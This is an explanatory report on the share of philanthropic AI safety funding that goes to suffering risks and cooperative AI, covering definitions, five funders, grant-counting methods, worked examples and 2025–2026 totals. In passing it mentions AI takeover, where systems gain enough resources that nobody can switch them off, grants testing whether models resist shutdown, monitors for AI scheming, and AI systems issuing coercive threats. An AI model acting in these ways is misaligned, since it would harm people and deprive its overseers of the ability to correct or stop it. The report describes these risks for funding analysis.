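# How much AI safety funding goes to suffering risks and cooperative AI?

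## What are suffering risks and cooperative AI, and who pays for work on them?

AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Philanthropists fund much of it, and most of their money goes towards stopping AI systems from seizing control of the world or preventing other catastrophes. A much smaller share goes to work on suffering risks and cooperative AI. Suffering risks are risks of suffering on a scale far beyond anything in history. Cooperative AI is research on how AI systems, and the people and institutions using them, can reach good joint outcomes and avoid damaging conflict. The two fields share funders, staff and some research questions, but people enter them for different reasons, which makes their share of the funding hard to measure.

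### Suffering, takeover, cooperation and welfare

A 2016 essay by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor gives the usual definition of suffering risks, or s-risks: "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* sorts these events by cause. Suffering can be a side effect, since a future civilisation might run scientifically useful simulations of evolution so detailed that the simulated animals feel hunger and pain. Someone can also cause it on purpose, as a sadistic dictator with powerful technology might. Or it can arise without any agent causing it, among wild animals on other planets. Nothing on this scale has happened. DiGiovanni's nearest precedent is factory farming (the world's meat producers were killing about 70 billion land animals a year by 2020), and he accepts that the worst s-risks look much less likely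 than human extinction.

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes. For example, a system might acquire so much money, computing power and influence that nobody could switch it off, then use the planet's resources for a goal its designers never intended. Takeover and s-risk can each occur without the other. The Alignment Forum's *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)* classes an AI that wipes out humanity as a non-suffering risk, presumably because extinction by itself does not fill the future with suffering beings. Conversely, a dictator could inflict enormous suffering with AI systems that obeyed every order.

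Alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, may even add to the danger when it nearly succeeds. DiGiovanni's example is a language model that OpenAI meant to train away from outputs people rated badly, but a bug caused the training to push the model towards them. A similar bug in training a powerful system to reduce suffering could lead the system to increase it.

Cooperative AI deals with what happens when several AI systems interact. *CLR's work on multi-agent systems*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes an experiment by Stastny and colleagues in which learning programs played a game where two players want to spend the evening together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Programs from separate training runs, which stood in for systems trained and released by rival companies, often reached an outcome that was worse for both than another available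 one. The same algorithm did not produce this problem in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where only one outcome looks like cooperation. The Bach and Stravinsky game has two such outcomes, so the players also need a shared way of choosing between them.

AI welfare is work on whether AI systems can be conscious or suffer, and how people should treat them if they can. Funders also call it digital minds or digital sentience work. In its *Request for Proposals*, Longview Philanthropy seeks research on which features go along with sentience and how far AI systems have them. The subject is relevant to s-risks because future digital minds could vastly outnumber biological ones, but a philosopher can study whether today's chatbots feel anything without having a view on how many digital minds there might be.

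### Why people worried about suffering study bargaining

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a London charity that works on s-risks, counts deliberately caused suffering among the largest s-risks. It explains that such suffering could result from conflict between AI systems. Suppose one AI system wants resources that another controls. If the second system's owners care about suffering, threatening to create a great deal of it is an effective threat. If the target has committed itself never to give in, and the threatener has committed itself always to carry out its threats, the suffering happens although neither side wanted it.

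Bargaining can also fail because each side may misjudge how far the other will go and has a reason to bluff, or because neither can make a binding promise. One side may also mistake an innocent act for an attack, which CLR compares to the false alarm of a nuclear launch that the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov faced. All of this can happen between systems that do exactly what their owners intend, so CLR does not expect alignment alone to prevent it. Spite, which means valuing harm to others for its own sake, would be a failure of alignment itself. Some humans have such preferences, perhaps because a readiness to take revenge even when it hurt them signalled resolve to their ancestors' rivals, and training AI systems against one another might create similar pressures.

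In one example of this research, Caspar Oesterheld and Tobias Baumann proposed a way to limit the harm from threats. An AI system would adopt a "surrogate goal", an extra goal about something harmless, such as that nobody press a certain button. If the system responds to threats to press the button exactly as it would to threats against what its owners value, a threatener loses nothing by threatening to press the button instead. If bargaining then breaks down and the threatener presses the button, nobody suffers.

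CLR argues that even superintelligent agents may end up in conflict, because intelligence does not remove private information or undo commitments already made, and early systems may lock in bad bargaining behaviour before anyone can ask a wiser successor for help. It grants that such agents will often reach a deal, since fighting wastes resources on both sides, and that some very smart people think it overrates the danger. People also disagree about how hard prevention would be. Preventing only the worst conflicts seems easier than solving alignment as a whole, but preventing them after alignment has failed may be harder than preventing the failure. CLR's overview assumes that catastrophic conflict is likely enough to matter and defers the full argument, so the link between s-risks and cooperative AI rests mostly on game theory and the record of human wars.

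### Where the two fields part

Many people work on cooperative AI with no special concern for suffering. CLR points to two research agendas with other motives, and thinks greater cooperativeness is valuable to anyone who cares about the long-run future. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds the field, wants to improve the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI "for the benefit of all". It defines this intelligence as the skills that promote cooperation between humans, machines or organisations. Suffering does not appear in that mission. The foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, which closed in August 2026, brought in a philanthropic science funder, an AI company and a British government research agency. None of the three has a declared focus on s-risks.

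Some cooperative AI research could conceivably make s-risks worse. The foundation warns that the abilities that let a system commit to an agreement would also let it commit to a coercive threat. The foundation therefore tries to favour research that advances cooperation faster than coercion.

The fields still overlap in funding and people. The foundation began with money from a Swiss grantmaker now called Macroscopic Ventures. Jesse Clifton, who led CLR until January 2025, is now a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic and a trustee of the foundation. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), the foundation helped pay for CLR's experiments on whether training AI models on purely competitive games makes them spiteful. CLR does this work to reduce s-risks, but the foundation funds it as work on cooperative AI, so the grant could reasonably be recorded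 under either field.

### The five funders

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025, researches causes, recommends grants and advises donors. It grew out of a partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who still supply most of its money, but its funds are now open to other donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

The Survival and Flourishing Fund is a "virtual fund" that organizes applications and evaluations so that wealthy donors can decide where to give. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has been the donor since 2019, and Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that Moskovitz joined as a second donor in the main round of 2026.

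The Long-Term Future Fund, part of EA Funds at the Centre for Effective Altruism, pooled donations from the public and made mostly small grants, many of them to individuals. In August 2026 its managers announced in *Closing the LTFF* that they were stepping back and spending the remaining money, and EA Funds replaced the fund with the Transformative AI Fund.

Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss nonprofit founded in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research. It became Polaris Ventures in July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures*, and later took its current name. It doesn't seek outside donations. Its past investments include two early funding rounds of the AI company Anthropic, according to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*.

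The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), called the Foundational Research Institute until March 2020, mainly does research but also runs a small grant programme, the CLR Fund. CLR's *About us* page includes among its funders individual donors and institutions such as Macroscopic Ventures, Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

CLR is therefore a funder that receives money from three of the other four funders. Moskovitz's money also now reaches AI safety through two of the five.

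### How a grant becomes public

A grant starts when someone applies or a funder approaches them. Coefficient Giving and Macroscopic find most of their grantees through their own research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the CLR Fund take applications, as the Long-Term Future Fund did.

After a funder decides on a grant, the money may come from an organization with a different name. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* explains that its staff typically recommend a grant to the Good Ventures Foundation, another affiliate, or a donor-advised fund, a charitable account that a host institution legally controls and a donor advises. Legal checks follow, and these commonly take 45 to 90 days for a charity outside the United States. More than 99% of Coefficient Giving's recommendations have been approved, so its recommended and paid grants differ mainly in timing.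 A grant that staff agree to in November may well be paid the next year.

The public entry comes later still. Coefficient Giving says in *Our Process for Publishing Grants* that it publishes the "vast majority" of its grants, typically within a few months, though it groups some into a single entry and never publishes a few because publicity could endanger the recipient or undermine the work. The gaps can be large. As of 1 November 2026, Manifund could not find in the database a $160 million grant that Coefficient Giving had announced in July. EA Funds lists only the Long-Term Future Fund's public grants, giving the project, grantee and amount paid for each. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fund* gives more detail than either. Its entry for a $1,300 grant for research on why AI models sometimes turn broadly malicious after narrow training includes the payment date (21 October 2025), the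 managers who made the decision and the charity that sent the money.

American tax returns are a second source, but a slow one. Candid's *Grants data fact sheet* says that US data for a given year is complete about two years after that year ends, so the 2025 data should be complete around the end of 2027.

A keyword search of these records for "suffering" can miss grants to a charity whose main purpose is to reduce suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) deliberately left the word out of its present name because academics tended to associate it with direct charity or activism.

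### Promised, recommended, paid

Published figures mix commitments (money promised), recommendations (a fund's advice to a donor) and payments (money the recipient has received). The Cooperative AI Foundation describes the $15 million behind it as a "commitment" from Macroscopic, while the EA Forum page *Cooperative AI Foundation* calls it a "grant". Neither term shows how much of the money had arrived by a given year.

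The same money can also be counted twice. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcements* lists $500,000 from the foundation to a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University that studies game theory for AI agents, and another $3 million from Macroscopic, under its first name. Adding both to the foundation's own $15 million gives $18.5 million. But the $500,000 probably came out of that $15 million, in which case the original donor promised only $18 million. Passing on another funder's money in this way is called regranting.

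Recommendations need a different correction. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* explains that the fund subtracts an urgent early grant from the total its main round later recommends for the same organisation, and recommends only the remainder. If the early grant is $50,000 and the later recommendation is $120,000, the organisation gets a further $70,000, and anyone who adds the two published figures overstates its income by $50,000. If the round recommends only $30,000, the organisation gets nothing more but keeps the $50,000. This is why the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $19.01 million recommended but $19.86 million to be distributed. The fund can also withdraw a recommendation, as it did in October 2026, three days after publishing it, although it had already paid an early grant to the same researcher.

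Annual totals also depend on how multi-year grants are counted. Coefficient Giving's 2025 grant of $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, covers three years. All of it falls in 2025 if grants are counted by date of award, but only a third does if they are spread evenly over their terms.

### The share as a fraction

What one wants to know, for 2025 and for 2026, is the size of this fraction:

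money for suffering risks and cooperative AI ÷ money for AI safety

The numerator and denominator both need defining. The numerator could be a narrow, middle or wide count. The narrow count includes only organisations and projects whose stated aim is to reduce suffering risks. The middle count adds cooperative AI, and the wide count also adds AI welfare and work on malevolent actors misusing AI. The denominator could be all AI safety funding or only takeover-focused funding, meaning grants whose stated purpose is to prevent AI takeover. Either could cover the five funders or every funder with public records.

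People in the field disagree about what counts as AI safety. A commenter on *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* tentatively declined to endorse a fund for digital sentience, expecting that its grants would not be chosen by working backward from the goals of preventing AI takeover or making the long-term future go well if there is no takeover. A donor with that view might exclude much AI welfare work from AI safety. But to calculate a share, any funding counted in the numerator must also be counted in the denominator. Dividing by takeover-focused funding alone compares two largely separate sums, which is reasonable, but the result could in principle exceed 100%.

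## Which grants should count?

A grant could count as suffering-risk or cooperative AI funding based on motive (why the funder paid), subject (what the researchers study) or effect (what the work is likely to achieve). These rules often lead to different classifications, as with two grants to the University of Michigan. In 2021 the Center on Long-Term Risk's CLR Fund supported the computer scientist Michael Wellman with $251,060 for research on bargaining agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation later awarded Wellman and Mithun Chakraborty $347,424, for 2024 to 2026, to measure how cooperative AI agents are.

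Both grants fund ways of studying how AI agents deal with one another, so they belong together if classified by subject. Classifying them by motive would separate them, because CLR wanted to reduce s-risks and the foundation wanted more cooperative AI. Classifying them by effect would mean guessing whether better tools for studying bargaining will prevent conflicts between powerful AI systems. Even the CLR Fund's managers disagreed about the ultimate merit of Wellman's research.

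### Motive, subject and effect

Grants are easiest to classify by motive when the funder has a single declared purpose. The CLR Fund's managers choose the people and projects they think will do most to reduce s-risks, so all their grants count if motive is the test. One of these grants was £9,060 for three months of research on simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. It would be classed as ordinary machine learning if grants were sorted by subject.

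But research often has several funders. *CoopEval* (2026), by Emanuel Tewolde, Vincent Conitzer and colleagues, tests ways of sustaining cooperation among language-model agents. It acknowledges support from the Cooperative AI Foundation; Macroscopic Ventures; a charitable fund advised by Jaan Tallinn; the Survival and Flourishing Fund; the AI Safety Fund, which AI companies and philanthropists fund jointly; and public bodies in Germany and Canada. These funders had different reasons for paying, and there is no obvious way to divide one paper among them.

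Classifying grants by subject avoids guessing at motives, and the title is often enough to do it. However, this method also includes work only distantly related to suffering. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave Stanford researchers $500,000 to model how people judge whether one agent has helped or hindered another. It also gave $213,707 to a Harvard project on AI support for negotiators in humanitarian crises. A third grant, of 639,830 Swedish kronor, went to Sophia Hatz at Uppsala University to measure the capabilities that AI systems could use for coercion. The third grant is much closer to CLR's concern about threats than the other two, but all three count as cooperative AI when classified by subject.

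Most donors ultimately care about effect, but it is by far the hardest of the three to judge. *CoopEval* warns that agents may "cooperate" at the expense of everyone else, as colluding firms do. Counting by effect can also make the category very broad. DiGiovanni thinks less political polarisation would arguably reduce s-risks, although many people work on polarisation only because they want better government. He accepts that where other people's goals lead to the same interventions, s-risks are less neglected than they appear.

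### The narrow, middle and wide counts

The narrow count includes a grant if either the charity's mission or the funder's reason for the grant states the aim of reducing s-risks. This count suits someone who wants to know how much people deliberately spend on s-risks. Lukas Gloor supports it in *AI alignment researchers may have a comparative advantage in reducing s-risks* by arguing that s-risk work isn't a subset of alignment work. A researcher who expects alignment to fail can still try to influence what the misaligned system is like, for example by making it less likely to have malevolent instincts. Few people would fund that without having s-risks in mind. However, the narrow count probably misses some useful work because of DiGiovanni's point about other people's goals.

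The middle count adds all cooperative AI grants, whatever the funder's reason. DiGiovanni's guide supports including them because it describes cooperative AI as arguably a more robust way to reduce s-risks than alignment. A funder with no special concern for suffering could also use this count to measure work on conflict between AI systems. Using it means including the Stanford and Harvard grants too.

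The wide count, which includes grants on AI welfare and malevolent actors, appeals to people who think large-scale suffering could have many causes. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* lists human misuse, uncontrolled misaligned AI, and uncontrolled AI aligned with flawed values as possible causes. Longview Philanthropy's *Consortium for Digital Sentience Research and Applied Work*, which it runs with Macroscopic Ventures and The Navigation Fund, aims to ensure that any digital beings that exist "flourish rather than suffer".

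AI welfare grants are less clearly connected to suffering on an astronomical scale. The manager of Longview Philanthropy's digital sentience fund says the main goal is a good long-term future if there is no AI takeover. A critic replied that broad field-building mostly attracts people who ask whether AIs are conscious or how to improve their welfare soon, and that most newcomers never think about which minds will eventually fill the universe. The fund could therefore pay for work that barely addresses s-risks, even if its manager has the right motive.

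The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours lists s-risks, the moral status of digital minds and catastrophic AI misuse as separate problems. Keeping them separate seems the better default, and the wide count is best read as an upper bound. The choice can matter a lot because the field is so small. Longview Philanthropy's Digital Sentience Fund announced about $2.5 million of vetted projects that still needed funding. Funding all of them would raise the wide count but probably not the other two.

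### Three denominators

The most natural denominator for a donor is all philanthropic AI safety money. This includes grants for work on AI takeover and misuse, for training new researchers, and for everything else philanthropists fund as AI safety.

Someone who sees s-risks and takeover as rival priorities may prefer to divide by takeover-focused funding alone. The result then depends on how one reads each grant's purpose, because much AI safety funding has no stated connection to takeover. For example, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects. One, at Apollo Research, studies monitors for "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. That project is plainly relevant to takeover, but several of the others deal with biological or cyber threats.

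The widest denominator adds spending by companies and governments. It suits someone asking how neglected a problem is, because alignment engineers employed by companies also affect how much a donor's next dollar can add. Government funding is already large enough to complicate the calculation. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) supports alignment research such as a Stanford project on making AI training more predictable. In Canada, the research organisation CIFAR runs a programme for the national AI safety institute (CIFAR, 2026). One of its projects, by Zhijing Jin in Toronto, uses game theory to seek guarantees about how groups of AI agents will behave.

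Jin's project is arguably cooperative AI, so a broader count of AI safety funding can also include more funding for cooperative AI. The same is true of the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, which has philanthropic, company and government backers. A count of philanthropic funding should include only part of that $10 million, but the widest count can include all of it.

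Under the broadest definition of total AI safety funding, the largest item may well be what AI companies spend on their own safety staff. No grant database covers that spending, so any share of this total will be a rough estimate.

### Does preventing takeover also reduce suffering risks?

There is a good argument that the gap between the two kinds of funding is smaller than it looks. DiGiovanni thinks an AI system outside human control might run enormous numbers of suffering computations to make and carry out its plans, and might be especially willing to start conflicts. Alignment would remove much of that danger and leave people better able to think carefully, for instance about how to settle space without spreading suffering.

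Some of the founding texts on s-risks support parts of this argument. In *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), Althaus and Gloor imagine a misaligned AI that builds fleets of worker robots and simulates ancestral Earths, with no reason to care whether the minds involved suffer. They grant in a footnote that some AI safety work may make both human extinction and this kind of suffering less likely. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017), by Kaj Sotala and Gloor, treats advanced AI as both a source of s-risks and a possible remedy. If one accepts all this and counts grants by their effects, most alignment grants belong in the numerator and much of the gap disappears.

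Suffering-focused writers mostly resist that conclusion. One objection is that alignment only makes AI do what somebody wants. DiGiovanni points out that even people with ordinary values might spread sentient life through space without preventing the misery in it. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* adds that aligning AI with society's present values could lock in their flaws. Althaus and Gloor compare reducing extinction risk to buying more lottery tickets, where each ticket is a possible future. This raises the chance of utopia but also the chance of something terrible, so they would rather improve the mix of possible futures.

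A stranger objection is that an alignment attempt that nearly works could be worse than one that fails completely. Brian Tomasik's essay *Near miss*, published by Reducing Suffering, begins with an AI that has learned human values perfectly. A cosmic ray then flips the sign of its goal, and the AI minimises everything people care about. Tomasik calls this a toy example, and error-correcting memory would deal with the cosmic ray. In his slightly more realistic case, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy minds, but its idea of a happy mind is a little wrong and the minds it creates have severe mental illnesses. An AI whose only goal was making paperclips would have no reason to create those minds.

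Tomasik pictures the risk of a near miss as rising and then falling as alignment research improves. The risk is about zero with no research, because nobody has tried to give the AI human values, and zero with perfect research. Whether the next grant raises or lowers this risk therefore depends on whether research has passed the point where the risk is highest.

He also does a rough calculation, which he doesn't treat as his considered view. If the future will contain, on average, a millionth of the suffering it could, and a sign flip would produce the maximum, then values that oppose suffering do more harm than good when the probability of a flip is above one in a million. He also says it isn't obvious that near misses are worse overall, because an AI with roughly human values might at least avoid torture, while a paperclip maximiser would be willing to simulate minds in agony if that helped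 it plan.

In a 2021 forum discussion, *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks more than it increases them?*, Michael St Jules raised the question of how much this applies to an actual grant. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who declared a conflict of interest, answered by comparing building an AI to throwing a dart. The bullseye is an AI that does what people want, and parts of the surrounding board are s-risks. Missing the board means an AI that fills the world with something like paperclips, which he scores as zero. If developers would otherwise miss the board, improving their aim could be dangerous, because the dart might land on an s-risk. But Byrnes expects them to hit the board anyway, since everyone who builds an AI wants it to do roughly what they intend. In that case, safety research moves the dart towards the bullseye.

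St Jules was not convinced that better alignment always helps. A better-aligned AI might take more interest in creating sentient beings, some of whom would suffer, and other agents could threaten to harm what it cares about. Byrnes conceded that an AI with a full set of human values would face extra risks from sign errors and threats, but replied that safety research also includes studying those errors and asking whether anyone should build such an AI.

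Byrnes's premise looks right, and Gloor similarly says that AI companies would try to align their systems even if altruistic researchers stopped. That weakens the case against alignment grants, because withdrawing them would not keep the world on the safe left-hand side of Tomasik's hump. But the premise doesn't show that the grants reduce s-risks by much. Gloor finds it hard to tell whether extra alignment work raises or lowers s-risks, and expects its effect in either direction to be smaller than that of the most targeted work.

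Counting grants by effect would mean giving every alignment grant a weight, and informed people disagree about whether that weight is positive. Motive and subject are better criteria for deciding which grants to count. The argument about effect still matters for judging how worrying a small share of funding would be.

### Three real grants

| Grant | Funder's motive | Subject | Effect on s-risks | Smallest count that includes it |
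|---|---|---|---|---|
| £74,344 for a study of spite and similar goals at CLR | Cooperation | Cooperative AI | Probably reduces them | Narrow |
| Study of sanctioning at the University of Toronto (no separate amount published) | General AI safety | Cooperative AI | Unclear | Middle |
| £18,000 for a PhD on attitudes to animals and digital minds | Reducing s-risks | AI welfare, in part | Unclear | Narrow |

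The Cooperative AI Foundation awarded £74,344 to Mia Taylor at CLR for 2025 to 2026. The project is about "other-regarding" goals, meaning goals that depend on what other agents want, such as spite. Taylor is asking whether a model that sees more spiteful behaviour in its training data is more likely to acquire spite as a goal during later reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards. The grant is cooperative AI by subject and by the funder's motive, which is to learn how to train for cooperative dispositions, but CLR's own aim in studying spite puts it in the narrow count. It belongs in the philanthropic denominator but not the takeover-focused one, because although unintended goals are also a standard worry about takeover, preventing takeover is not the grant's stated purpose.

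The AI Safety Fund's grant to the University of Toronto is for research on how sanctions might regulate groups of language-model agents. In public goods games, each player does best by letting the others pay for something everybody shares. Sanctions are a common remedy, because free-riding is less attractive when players can pay to punish it. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), a related paper, reports that language models built to reason at length become free-riders in such games.

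The Toronto grant is general AI safety by motive, because the fund's stated purpose is to promote responsible development and minimise risks from advanced models, but its subject is cooperative AI, so it enters the middle count. The work could reduce or increase the risk of suffering. Sanctions might keep AI agents cooperating, but agents trained to punish could conceivably develop a taste for retribution, which DiGiovanni lists among the ways AI systems could come to cause suffering.

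The grant's exact size is also unclear, because the Frontier Model Forum, which manages the fund, says only that the 11 grantees received more than $5 million in total, an average of at least $450,000. The fund's money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as well as from philanthropists, and the announcement doesn't show which funder paid for which grant. The whole grant belongs in the widest denominator, but only an unknown part of it belongs in the philanthropic one.

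The AI welfare grant went to Ali Ladak for the final year of a PhD on the moral psychology of animals and digital minds. The grant would enter only the wide count if classified by subject, but it is narrow by motive because the money came from the CLR Fund. If Longview had paid for the same thesis, it would probably have been wide. DiGiovanni is cautious about the effect of this kind of work because more concern for other beings could prevent neglect, but it could also encourage future people to create many more of them, some with miserable lives. The Center on Long-Term Risk dates the payment to 20 December 2024, so a count by payment date leaves the grant out of 2025.

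### Ten invented grants

The following invented portfolio contains $10 million of philanthropic grants.

| | Grant | Amount | Smallest count that includes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detecting AI systems that plan to seize control | $3,000,000 | None (takeover) |
| 2 | Testing whether models resist shutdown | $2,000,000 | None (takeover) |
| 3 | Policy work to prevent loss of control | $1,500,000 | None (takeover) |
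| 4 | Testing whether chatbots help people make pathogens | $1,200,000 | None |
| 5 | Courses for new AI safety researchers | $900,000 | None |
| 6 | General support for an s-risk charity | $300,000 | Narrow |
| 7 | Study of spite at the same charity, paid for by a cooperative AI funder | $100,000 | Narrow |
| 8 | University research on bargaining between AI agents | $500,000 | Middle |
| 9 | Research on whether AI systems are sentient | $400,000 | Wide |
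| 10 | Keeping malevolent leaders from misusing AI | $100,000 | Wide |

The narrow count is grants 6 and 7, which total $400,000. Adding grant 8 gives a middle count of $900,000, and adding grants 9 and 10 gives a wide count of $1.4 million. The takeover-focused grants total $6.5 million. The widest denominator includes a hypothetical further $40 million of AI safety spending by companies and governments, of which $1 million goes to cooperative AI. That $1 million must also be added to the middle and wide counts.

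| Denominator | Narrow | Middle | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| All philanthropic AI safety money ($10 million) | 4% | 9% | 14% |
| Takeover-focused money only ($6.5 million) | 6.2% | 13.8% | 21.5% |
| All AI safety money ($50 million) | 0.8% | 3.8% | 4.8% |

The same ten grants can therefore produce a figure of 0.8% or 21.5%. Smaller choices also change the figures. If only the funder's motive counts, grant 7 drops out of the narrow count and the 4% becomes 3%.

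Counting grants by their effect on s-risks could change the answer more than any of this. If a dollar spent on preventing takeover reduces s-risks a tenth as much as a dollar in the narrow count, the takeover grants add the equivalent of $650,000 to that count, and its share of philanthropic money rises from 4% to 10.5%. If the near-miss worry is correct and each takeover dollar instead increases s-risks by a tenth of the amount that a narrow-count dollar reduces them, the share falls to −2.5%.

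## How much philanthropic money goes to AI safety as a whole?

Philanthropists gave about $566 million to AI safety in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. These totals are the sums of the rows in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, last updated on 1 November 2026 by Manifund, a crowdfunding platform for charitable projects. They are the most complete annual figures available, but one funder accounts for more than half of each total, and much of the 2026 total is a forecast.

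### Earlier counts

The field was tiny ten years ago. The Centre for Effective Altruism put total spending in 2017 at about $9 million. 80,000 Hours estimated about $40 million for 2019, counting only money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the best ways of doing good. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated $10 million to $50 million for 2020.

Stephen McAleese published a fuller overview in 2023 and later extended it to cover 2024. He added up AI safety grants by year from the databases of Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and the FTX Future Fund, a short-lived grantmaker tied to the FTX cryptocurrency exchange, which collapsed in 2022. He defined AI safety as research to reduce risks from advanced AI, so he left out work on jobs, fairness, privacy and disinformation.

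Open Philanthropy supplied about half of the Long-Term Future Fund's money, so McAleese removed those grants from Open Philanthropy's total to avoid counting them twice. He excluded FTX grants made after 1 August 2022 because many later recipients had to return the money. He guessed that about two-thirds of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants concerned AI. For 2023 he estimated a total of roughly $80 million, with about $46 million from Open Philanthropy, $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $4.3 million from the Long-Term Future Fund.

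His main count omitted smaller funds, most individual donors, academic grants and company spending, so he thought it was probably too low. He also left out a $665 million cryptocurrency donation to the Future of Life Institute in 2021, which would have been far larger than everything else. He counted multi-year grants by the date they were awarded, so some years look unusually large.

The gap between $80 million and $566 million exaggerates the growth, because the newer figure includes policy work and training as well as research. Coefficient Giving's yearly totals for its own grants to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and setting up organisations) are a better guide. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to this work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for over $1 billion in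 2026.

### The totals for 2025 and 2026

| Funder | 2025 ($m) | 2026, expected ($m) | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | The funder's plan |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | A target since removed from its website |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 | The funder's upper limit |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | 100 | A plan in a job advertisement |
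| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Grants so far, extended to a full year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | No figure | 10 | A pledge spread over several years |
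| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Grants so far, extended to a full year |
| Transformative AI Fund, formerly the Long-Term Future Fund | 1.2 | 4 | Mostly money left when the old fund closed |
| **Total** | **566.2** | **1,852** | |

Coefficient Giving makes up 72% of the 2025 total, so how one counts its grants affects that total more than any other choice. Manifund combines two of Coefficient Giving's funds, Navigating Transformative AI ($324.3 million) and GCR (global catastrophic risks) Opportunities ($85.0 million). Grants from the second fund need not concern AI. Using Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million would lower the field's total to about $508 million. That may be too low, since Coefficient Giving doesn't mention policy work when it describes the $351 million.

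The other corrections for 2025 are small. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), which sorts the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grantees based on their websites, puts AI at 86% of the money and biosecurity at 7%. Counting only the AI grants would lower the total by about $5 million. The table has no 2025 entry for the Astralis Foundation, which gave out more than $30 million in its first 18 months, or about $20 million a year if it spent evenly. It also leaves out the Future of Life Institute's $7.08 million of grants. A range of $500 million to $600 million allows for all of these corrections.

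The 2026 total is much less certain. Among the larger entries, only the Survival and Flourishing Fund's comes from a published list of grants. Coefficient Giving's public database listed less than $300 million for the two funds by mid-October, but the funder had committed $352 million in August alone, so its $1 billion plan is more credible than the database total makes it look.

Longview's entry is $200 million, down from about $350 million in an earlier edition of the Bulletin, also by Manifund. Manifund got the earlier estimate for the year by doubling the rise in the running total on Longview's website, from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. If the website's total was up to date on both occasions, the present figure looks cautious. Restoring the older estimate would bring the field to about $2 billion. Replacing three of the less certain entries with lower figures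 ($130 million for the OpenAI Foundation, $60 million for Astralis and $25 million for the Tactical Opportunities Fund) would bring it down to about $1.7 billion.

Some money appears in two rows of the table, though probably not enough to matter. Coefficient Giving partly funds BlueDot Impact's grants, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund made $2.77 million of its 2026 grants through Manifund. The Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons. Dustin Moskovitz, who also funds Coefficient Giving, is paying $29.03 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round and planned to give about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons. Even if all of this, including every BlueDot grant, were counted twice, the overlap would be about $50 million, less than 3% of the total.

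Total philanthropic funding for AI safety roughly tripled from 2025 to 2026, so a recipient's share can fall even if its funding doesn't. A charity that received $10 million in both years would have had 1.8% of the total in 2025 and 0.5% in 2026.

Later totals could grow far larger or shrink. Stan (2026) writes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that $40 billion a year depends on two AI companies listing on the stock market. Anthropic has since listed. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Manifund's founder, Chen (2026), worries about a crash in which the leading AI companies lose something like 80% of their value. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn are heavily exposed to AI, as the OpenAI Foundation plainly is. Macroscopic Ventures invested early in Anthropic, so a crash could also reduce one of the main sources of funding for suffering risks and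 cooperative AI.

### The other large funders

Most of the other large funders have little declared interest in suffering risks, but some of their money could count as funding for cooperative AI or AI welfare.

Longview Philanthropy, founded in 2018, moves most of its money by recommending grants to wealthy donors, and it also runs its own funds. One of these, the Frontier AI Fund, supported 18 organisations in its first nine months, to September 2025. Manifund's figure of $60 million for Longview in 2025 comes from a staff member's post. Longview reports more than $75 million, but that covers all its causes, including nuclear weapons policy.

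Longview sends reports on its private funds, including its Digital Sentience Fund, to donors but doesn't publish them. A count of AI welfare grants based on public records could therefore miss part of one of the field's main sources of funding, even though the $60 million includes that money without listing it separately.

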